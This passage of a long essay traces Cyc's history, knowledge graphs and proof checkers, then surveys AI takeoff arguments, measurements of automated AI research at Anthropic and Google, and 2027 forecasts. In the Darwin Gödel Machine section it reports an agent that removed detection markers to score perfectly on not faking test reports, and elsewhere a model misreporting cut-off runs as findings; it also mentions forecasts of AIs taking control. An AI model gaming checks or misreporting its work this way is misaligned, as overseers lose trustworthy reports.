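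Most of what outsiders know about the later contracts comes from Yuxi Liu, a doctoral student at Berkeley who searched old reports, talks and web archives for a history of Cyc. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) excerpts that history. Liu estimates that military and intelligence agencies supplied about half of Cycorp's money before 2010. One product, which ran from 2004 to 2008, was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in simple English, and Cyc displayed fragments of CycL that might match it. The analyst clicked on the right ones, and Cyc combined them into a query and returned the answer with the reasoning behind it.

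The Cleveland Clinic used a similar system to find heart patients for medical studies. Lenat said in 2019 that building it had taken 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base. This is the best evidence that a shared stock of knowledge saved work, as Lenat had predicted. But very general assertions, such as those about time and place, are used to answer almost any question, so a high rate of reuse does not show how much harder the job would have been without Cyc.

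### OpenCyc and Lucid

In 2001 Cycorp announced OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc meant to speed up data entry. The public could propose facts, and a technical board would review them. According to Liu, Lenat expected volunteers to bring Cyc by 2007 to 100 million assertions, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows. Cyc never came close to that number.

The full knowledge base was about 20 times as large as the public part. Bergman (2017) recalled that OpenCyc, at its height, also included an inference engine and a specification of CycL, so other programmers could build on it. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017, explaining that it had become "fragmented" and that people confused it with the other versions of Cyc. According to Liu, a separate version for researchers closed around 2019.

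Even well-connected outsiders had trouble getting access to the full system. Wolfram wanted to combine Cyc with Wolfram|Alpha, his company's question-answering program, to solve problems such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. His program could do the subtraction but lacked the fact that marbles that fall down a drain are lost. Lenat promised him access several times but never gave it, and eventually admitted he was worried that Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". Wolfram says that some time after 2015 there was "a strange attempt to sell us the technology".

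In 2016 a new company, Lucid, set out to sell Cyc more widely. Lenat attributed the timing to "the doneness of Cyc" (quoted in MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016), meaning that most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine. Lucid planned a personal assistant and was working with banks to detect insider trading. Cyc might, for example, learn from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and infer that they knew each other. This common-sense inference would be useful, but the builders of an ordinary fraud-detection program could also have written that rule.

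Cycorp now sells mainly to hospitals, the setting for which Feigenbaum's group built MYCIN. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* reports that more than 200 hospitals use its software. The programs assign billing codes, contest insurers' refusals to pay, and estimate how long patients will stay.

### Size and cost

The published figures come from different people, who may not have counted the same things. Lenat gave the 1995 figures and Hiltzik the 2001 figures. Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes the 2023 figures from the *New York Times*, and the last row is from Liu.

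| Date of figures | Assertions or rules | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 1 million | 100 | not given |
| 2001 | over 1.4 million | 500 | $50 million |
| 2023 | over 25 million | over 2,000 | not given |
| 2025 | about 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

By 2001 the Cyc project had spent all of the $50 million that Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted in 1987 and had used two and a half times the labour they budgeted. The average cost per assertion was about $36. Another $150 million later added some 28.6 million assertions, at about $5 each.

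The fall in cost fits Lenat's theory, which predicted that entry would get easier as Cyc's knowledge grew. Cycorp had built tools that used existing assertions to suggest generalisations and point out contradictions. Liu's alternative explanation is that many later assertions probably came from clients' own rules. Translating a rule a company has already written down is easier than working out what everyone knows about tables. Either way, the fall took more than twenty years, which is far slower than the rapid acceleration Lenat had expected once Cyc could read.

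### Reading never took over

Cyc made some progress with English. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that its grammar program could handle about 75 percent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, according to Liu, Cycorp tested a system that translated sentences into CycL and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its output correct.

An accuracy of 50 percent is too low for a knowledge base that builds conclusions on top of one another. If a conclusion depends on six assertions, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being right, all six are right less than 2 percent of the time. People therefore had to check every assertion. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that Cycorp's staff still did this by hand before entering each one. So after almost forty years, learning by reading had not become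 Cyc's main way of gaining knowledge, and Cyc had not reached the next stage, in which it would make discoveries through its own research.

Cyc needed common sense to understand English, but it also had to understand English to acquire that knowledge quickly. Lenat had expected Cyc to overcome this problem once people had entered enough axioms by hand, but 30 million, thirty times as many as he had first planned, were not enough.

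No leading AI system is known to have imported Cyc's assertions, although Hanson expected in 2008 that serious projects would want to. The companies that built language models trained them on ordinary text. Some academics did use Cyc's assertions. *NextKB*, a free knowledge base from Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group, includes material from OpenCyc, and the group's leader, Ken Forbus, said his researchers had used Cyc's representations for decades.

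### Did Cyc fail?

Cyc never became generally intelligent, and its known commercial uses were standard work for expert systems and databases, similar to what Oracle and IBM sell. Liu found no evidence that Cyc's supposed common sense gave Cycorp any advantage over such companies. In 2018 a speaker from Cycorp told a meeting of expert-system pioneers, "We are the last surviving large expert system company." Liu also quotes former employees who wrote online that programmers often hand-coded the answers Lenat believed Cyc had inferred, but treats these stories as unverified.

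In his obituary for Lenat, Marcus called Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" but an experiment that had never fully come together. He pointed out that very few AI companies last forty years, and thought the biggest problem for academics was that Cyc was proprietary. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. A year later, Davis suggested that Cycorp choose any task it liked and show Cyc doing it well, as IBM had done with Watson.

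The lack of published tests makes it hard to say how much common sense Cyc has, and it could be better at everyday reasoning than its critics think. But it clearly did not reach its original goal, because Lenat and Marcus themselves described a system that still depended on people to check each assertion. The paying customers are evidence that Cyc did useful work, but useful work for hospitals doesn't show that it was on the way to general intelligence. Liu is therefore right about the 1984 plan, and Marcus's more cautious judgement is fair to Cyc as software.

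### What Lenat and Marcus wanted from AI

Lenat died on 31 August 2023. He and Marcus had written nearly 40,000 words on the lessons of Cyc but never finished that paper. The shorter one they published a month before his death lists 16 abilities that a general AI should have before anyone trusts it where errors are costly. They fall into five rough groups:

| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | deduction, induction, analogy, finding the best explanation, weighing arguments for and against |
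| Expressing complex thoughts | handling words such as "every" and "some"; handling nested beliefs, hopes and plans |
| Coping with change | withdrawing conclusions when new facts arrive; keeping track of the context in which a statement is true |
| Understanding itself and others | explaining answers and giving sources, knowing its own limits, modelling what other people know, following ethical principles that anyone can inspect |
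| Practical needs | enough speed, enough language and perception for the job, broad and deep knowledge |

One of their examples shows how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc assumes the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
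2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and they smile when something makes them happy.
5. The person is therefore smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

Each rule has exceptions, so the result is only a strong argument. But a user who asks why can see every step.

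To reason quickly, Cyc used more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989, and a general theorem prover for when nothing else worked. Lenat found that over a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching the prover, so Cycorp switched it off around 2013. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued in 1987 that intelligence did not require any undiscovered method of reasoning. Cycorp managed without one, but only because programmers kept writing special methods, often after asking human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning.

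Lenat and Marcus thought language models lacked most of the 16 abilities. ChatGPT had invented a medical article with real authors' names on it. It told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They concluded that such models were mostly "remembering and espousing" rather than understanding or inferring.

That conclusion has not held up well, since by 2026 language models were finding long proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. The complaint that models do not know their own limits has held up better. In a recent example at Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly reported cut-off test runs as a finding. A model can also write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, whereas Cyc lists the steps it actually used.

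### Five ways to combine Cyc with a language model

Lenat and Marcus proposed joining Cyc with language models, and did not expect Cyc to replace the models. By 2026, other researchers had tried most of their ideas in some form, usually without Cyc.

Cyc could check a language model's claims and reject false ones. Programs now routinely check mathematics and computer code, where exact rules determine whether an answer is right. Everyday claims are harder to check because a checker with missing or outdated assertions would reject true statements or let false ones through.

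Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could also produce training text for language models. People hardly ever write that cats can breathe, but Cyc could derive millions or billions of such statements. Developers did begin training models on problems with machine-checked answers, but mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming. The models picked up most everyday facts from ordinary writing. In 2023 Wolfram suspected the reverse of the proposal was possible, with language models generating many of the statements that people had typed into Cyc.

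A third proposal was to have a language model translate English into CycL, which might at last have let Cyc learn by reading. When Cycorp asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day, the result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such errors and that the model could learn from the corrections. Liu points out that the proposal was awkward for Lenat, who had long argued that understanding English takes common sense and that a network trained from scratch can't have any. If he was right, the network should have been useless as a translator. Later models were much better at formal notation, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own logical rules for unfamiliar games. Cycorp still advertises Cyc as "codified human common sense and knowledge".

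Another idea was to give Cyc the latest statements in a conversation, let it work out what followed from them, and pass the conclusions back to the language model. This is less necessary now that models reason at length themselves, but a separate reasoning program may still help a small system. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that solves ARC puzzles without a neural network by searching for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that program search and neural networks work better together than separately. However, AlexNot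 relies on search and a few general patterns, so its success does not support building a store of millions of facts.

Cyc could also help explain statistical findings. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a statistical program looked for links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many of the links it found were due to chance. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene whose protein, about ten steps later, interfered with the renewal of bone and led to osteoporosis. Such a chain often implied something else that the researchers could look for in the patients' records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. This is a sensible way to combine the two methods, because the statistical program suggests links and the knowledge base helps people decide which ones are worth testing.

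Other researchers have built on the list without using Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds two abilities and tries to provide all 18 with a program that starts from a question and works backwards to the facts it needs. The paper describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed.

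### Knowledge graphs

The most common kind of hand-built knowledge in use today, the knowledge graph, is much simpler than Cyc. It stores facts as triples, each with two things and a relation between them, such as *Paris, capital of, France*. A program can follow the links from one triple to the next. To find the currency used in the city where a painter was born, for example, it goes from the painter to the city, then to the country, then to the currency.

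*Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) considers Cyc alongside three projects of this kind. Wikidata is a free database linked to Wikipedia and edited by volunteers. DBpedia extracts triples from Wikipedia's articles. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that website owners use to label a page's contents for search engines, so that a program can tell a recipe's cooking time from its number of servings. Guha, who had led much of the early work on Cyc with Lenat, helped create Schema.org.

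Triples are fast to search and easy to share, but they express far less than CycL. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother." The sentences have the same form, but all Swedes have the same king and do not all have the same mother. CycL can express the difference exactly. A plain graph can record who the king is and who each person's mother is, but it cannot express that everyone has a mother, including people it does not list.

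Forbus told Marcus that knowledge bases with a billion facts were common in industry, but that Cyc was still the most advanced in the range of thoughts it could express. Most buyers evidently found many simple facts more useful than that range. The industrial knowledge bases mainly hold facts that people look up, whereas Lenat had wanted to write down the common sense everyone already has.

### Proof checkers

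Hand-built formal knowledge and learned systems now work together most closely in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Since 2017, hundreds of volunteers have built mathlib, a shared Lean library that covers much of a university mathematics course and a good deal beyond. It is a knowledge base, with an ontology of mathematical objects and a very large number of statements about them.

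Suppose a language model has to prove that the square of an even number is even. The library defines a number *n* as even if there is a number *r* such that *n* = *r* + *r*, so the model has to find a number that gives *n* × *n* when added to itself. If it proposes *r* × *r*, the check fails. When *n* is 6, for example, *r* is 3, and 9 + 9 is 18, not 36. If it proposes *r* × *n*, the checker replaces the first *n* in *n* × *n* with *r* + *r* and uses a rule from the library to get *r* × *n* + *r* × *n*, so the proof passes. The model can guess any number of times, because the checker rejects wrong guesses.

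Computer checking also helps with old mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude unlocks Gödel's notebooks as research gates give way* that in a matter of days Claude worked through transcriptions of 1,009 pages from the logician Kurt Gödel's notebooks and found 663 theorems. One of the reconstructed proofs passed a computer check. Readers can therefore trust that proof without trusting Claude, but the check is no evidence about the other 662 theorems.

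The library resembles Cyc in its formal language and years of manual data entry. But Lenat thought a machine could not learn much without hand-built knowledge, so Cyc's assertions had to come first. Language models learned from text first, and the library mainly helps to catch their mistakes. Cyc's engine also had to find its own chains of reasoning, while a proof checker only has to follow the steps it receives, which is usually much easier.

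Mathematics also avoids the problem that took up so much of the Cyc team's time. The definition of an even number has no exceptions, so nobody has to think of cases like the frozen water or the lid on the glass. The difficulty returns when someone translates an ordinary question into formal language. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is what Gödel, or anyone else, meant.

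## Takeoff arguments and the evidence from learned systems, 2023–2026

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, scored the forecasts in the published Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. The scorer kept only claims that fifteen years of ordinary progress could test, and for each one asked whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by what happened in those years.

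Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, since the leading AI systems of 2023 made no use of it. He also did better on brain emulation. Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely than AI to arrive first, but they looked as distant as they had in 2008, while AI was advancing quickly. The scorer counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, and had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. But the image-recognition network of 2012 owed much of its success to fast graphics processors, and the computation used in large training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Hanson had also expected AI designs to converge, and by 2023 most leading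 systems used the transformer. An improvement to one system usually helped the others, as he had predicted, because a better transformer was useful for speech, images and text.

The scorer left two disputes open. The first was how much AI depends on human knowledge, since AlphaGo Zero had learned without it but language models were learning from a large share of everything people had written. The second was whether progress had come from a few big insights or many small ones, since the transformer was a simple idea that took a great deal of engineering to exploit. Overall, the scorer thought Hanson had done a little better, though the sample was small.

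Many commenters disagreed. One wrote that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that each skill would need its own engineering, in which case a single network that learned many skills should have surprised him. Another compared giving researchers in 2008 a shipment of modern processors with giving them the transformer paper. Researchers with only the processors would still have had to invent the transformer, while those with only the paper could have started on the computers they had and then bought more. This is a fair objection to treating hardware and algorithms as alternatives, because nobody buys a billion dollars' worth of chips without an algorithm that can use them, but it doesn't show that the guess about the desktop computer was right.

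A later reviewer of the scoring was harsher on both men. He or she wrote that a forecast may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after the time for it has passed.

### Do models share what they learn?

The sharpest disagreement in the comments was about whether AIs could share what they had learned. The scorer had pointed out that developers could merge two image generators by averaging their weights, and took this as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs would store the same concept in incompatible ways. Several commenters replied that averaging works only when both networks were trained from the same partly trained network.

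Suppose a network has one unit that responds to glasses and another that responds to dogs, and a second network, trained separately, has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work well. But averaging their weights position by position produces a network in which each unit responds half to glasses and half to dogs, which is useless. Two copies of one network usually keep their units in the same order after different further training, so averaging their weights can combine what they learned.

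Most large language models have no such common ancestor. One commenter doubted that two models trained on texts containing different facts could easily be combined into one that had learned both. Others replied that researchers had joined separately trained language and vision networks, and that there was little reason to join two language models that had learned from much the same text. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, as hobbyists were already doing with GPT-4's answers to improve small free models, but this is closer to teaching than to copying what the first model has learned.

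Yudkowsky was therefore mostly right that separately trained AIs can't simply exchange concepts. This mattered less for locality than he had expected, because companies could share nearly everything else: network designs, published methods, training text and models' answers. But this depended on people choosing to publish, and a company that gets far ahead has a reason to stop publishing.

### One number for takeoff

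Later work on takeoff reduces much of the 1998 and 2008 arguments to one number, the returns to AI research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this number, *r*, in a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it plays the same role as the exponent in the growth equation of the 2008 debate.

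Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Since the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
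|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 times | 2.83 times |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times |
| 3.6 | 1.21 times | 0.61 times |

Above 1, progress speeds up until the software approaches some physical limit. Below 1, it slows down even though AIs do all the work. Hanson's 1998 model, in which an AI tries its easiest ideas first, has the same threshold.

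Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly a kind of software improved with how much effort people put into it. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which puts the two best-known cases on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60 percent chance that, once AI could fully automate the research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

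These forecasts are much more precise than anything in the 2008 debate, but their precision comes from the model, not from the data. The range for *r*, chosen partly by judgement, runs from a clear slowdown to explosive growth. In the past data, the number of researchers and the number of computers they used grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement.

### Would scarce computers slow it down?

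AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a test may use thousands of chips for weeks. If an AI company suddenly gained a million tireless researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips. Whether this would prevent a takeoff depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. When it is zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The next table shows how much research output grows if labour grows but the stock of chips does not, in a standard model that gives both inputs equal weight.

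| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would put no ceiling on progress. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data gave a value near zero. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to decide between these results.

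The main question is whether small experiments can substitute for full-sized ones. The scaling laws suggest that they often can, but the mistake in the first scaling law shows that small experiments can also mislead. Davidson has argued that chips are a weaker constraint than they look, because better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and better researchers choose more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early. He also points out that as the largest models grew, companies could run fewer full-sized experiments, yet the software kept improving.

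Human labour can be a bottleneck too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered a strict case in which researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researchers could at most double their output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar case at Anthropic, which develops Claude, where people reviewing the code became the new bottleneck. Kwa's limit lasts only as long as people have to do the other half of the work. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI does everything and only the supply of computing power limits the pace.

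### Programs that search for better programs

Two systems from May 2025 show on a small scale what happens when AI improves AI software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a language model with an evolutionary search:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best versions found so far and shows them to the language model.
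3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs each new version, and good ones join the collection for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

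AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model behind it, which is recursive self-improvement, though the gain was very small. It made one piece of the training code 23 percent faster, but that code was only a small part of the job, so training time fell by 1 percent. At 1 percent per round, doubling the speed of training would take about 70 rounds. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and wrote that each round of this feedback took months.

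The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is closer to Eurisko because it edits its own code. It begins as a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, change them and run tests. The agent examines its own failures, proposes a change to itself and produces a modified copy. The system tests each copy on programming problems and keeps it in an archive if it still works. Later copies can descend from any agent in the archive, including mediocre ones whose descendants might perform better.

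After 80 rounds, the best agent could repair 50 percent of the real software faults in the first test, up from 20 percent at the start. On a second test, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes were sensible, such as editing files more precisely and comparing several attempted repairs. The score on the first test reached only 39 percent when the researchers stopped the agents from improving the part that proposed changes, and 23 percent when they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

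The underlying language model never changed, which limited the gains. The best agent's score rose to about 60 percent when the researchers gave it a newer model, which it could not have built itself. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. One agent, whose task was to stop falsely reporting that it had run tests, got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false reports. Eurisko had similarly learned to raise its own scores before it stalled.

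Both systems need a program to score their results, much as Eurisko needed a simulator for its fleets. They improve steadily when they have one, but they depend on language models that large companies trained by other means. Evidence on whether the whole process is speeding up has to come from inside those companies.

### Claude's share of the work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the measured work but did none of it entirely by itself.

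IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that kind of task was on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

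The 26 percent would be too high if the model overrated its own contribution. The rise since February is harder to explain that way, unless the model's bias also grew. But the share of tasks doesn't measure speed, because Claude might lead a quarter of the work and save little time if people still do the hardest parts and everything else has to wait for those parts.

Other measurements test the hard parts more directly. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult moments in real research projects. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models given the code and data could reproduce the results of about 20 percent of a set of published papers in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Both results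 improved over time, although reproducing a known result is much easier than finding a new one.

### How much faster did Anthropic become?

The best evidence on speed comes from an outside investigation by METR. Its team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

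METR's central measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR judged overall that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

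METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

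Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. The published figures also cover tasks that a program can mark, where models improve fastest. No model met the standard for employees when Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, so other abilities may lag far behind.

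Suppose METR is right, though. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. Her argument has three steps, which are easier to follow with made-up numbers.

First, better methods are only one source of progress. Suppose a company's models used to improve ninefold a year, threefold from more training computation and threefold from better methods. Progress at twice the speed would be 81-fold a year. If more computation still contributes threefold, better methods must contribute 27-fold, which is three factors of three, so methods have to improve three times as fast as before.

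Next, finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the company needs nine times as much labour (three squared). Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She arrived at a speed-up of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that AI sped up their work about twelvefold.

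The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and other assumptions could have given five or twenty. The calculation is more useful for testing whether there is a hard bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the table above, no amount of labour could make methods improve more than twice as fast, but METR's central estimate requires a larger speedup. So if the estimate is right, and Anthropic's experiments did not get many more chips, scarce computing power was not yet limiting research that strongly.

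The size of the change surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Secrecy was part of the reason, since the scores of Anthropic's public models showed one jump but no clear change in the trend. The change in trend became visible only when the unreleased models were included.

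### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computation and to investment in how the laboratory was organised.

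Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. By this he meant AI that helps to build its successors.

The two accounts could both be true, because Google had released further models in the meantime and AI can do much of the work without speeding up progress. If new ideas are getting harder to find, as Hanson argued in 1998, a laboratory may need ever more AI labour just to keep its old pace, and the index would then stay steady even though AI was helping. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Google has not published a later measurement that shows an acceleration.

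### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings immediately affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small group, had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. For most of 2026 the group thought the scenario was too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

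In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. Their main milestone was the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance of it before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

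They combined several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how automated Anthropic's tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff think AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

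The dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on what Anthropic measured or what its staff believed, so they are not independent. The last row has a further problem. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, but even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. When a model gives the facts such a low probability, the few runs that match them may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had published quickly, might have made errors, and could not yet explain why the model had been wrong.

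Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be more gradual, now thought AIs might take control within six to twelve months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. One good reason for doubt is that nearly all of these updates rest on one estimate for one company, and most of the evidence for that estimate is secret.

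So far the acceleration fits neither side of the old argument well. A pace that doubles over a year is far slower than a takeoff in a week, and Yudkowsky had thought such intermediate speeds unlikely. It is also much faster than the past rates at which Hanson had thought human-level AI might take centuries.

### How far the gains have stayed in one firm

Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believed it had methods that its rivals lacked but could use. This supports Yudkowsky on one point, because a leading project was keeping its improvements to itself, and Hanson on another, because information that would speed up a rival must be usable in the rival's systems.

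The companies also keep their best models to themselves for a time. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that they use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AIs as members of the public do, and so can get much more out of the same model.

Nevertheless, no company had got far ahead of all the others by late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models that did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and small teams could build strong systems on free Chinese models. The leading companies needed enormous numbers of chips made by other firms and were hard to overlook, unlike the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky described in 2011.

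A modest lead could matter more if the acceleration continues. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If research inside the leading company runs ten times as fast as before, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Even if the rival is accelerating too, it would still be that far behind on the day the leader reached some decisive ability.

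Lifland and colleagues thought that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

### The old opponents in 2026

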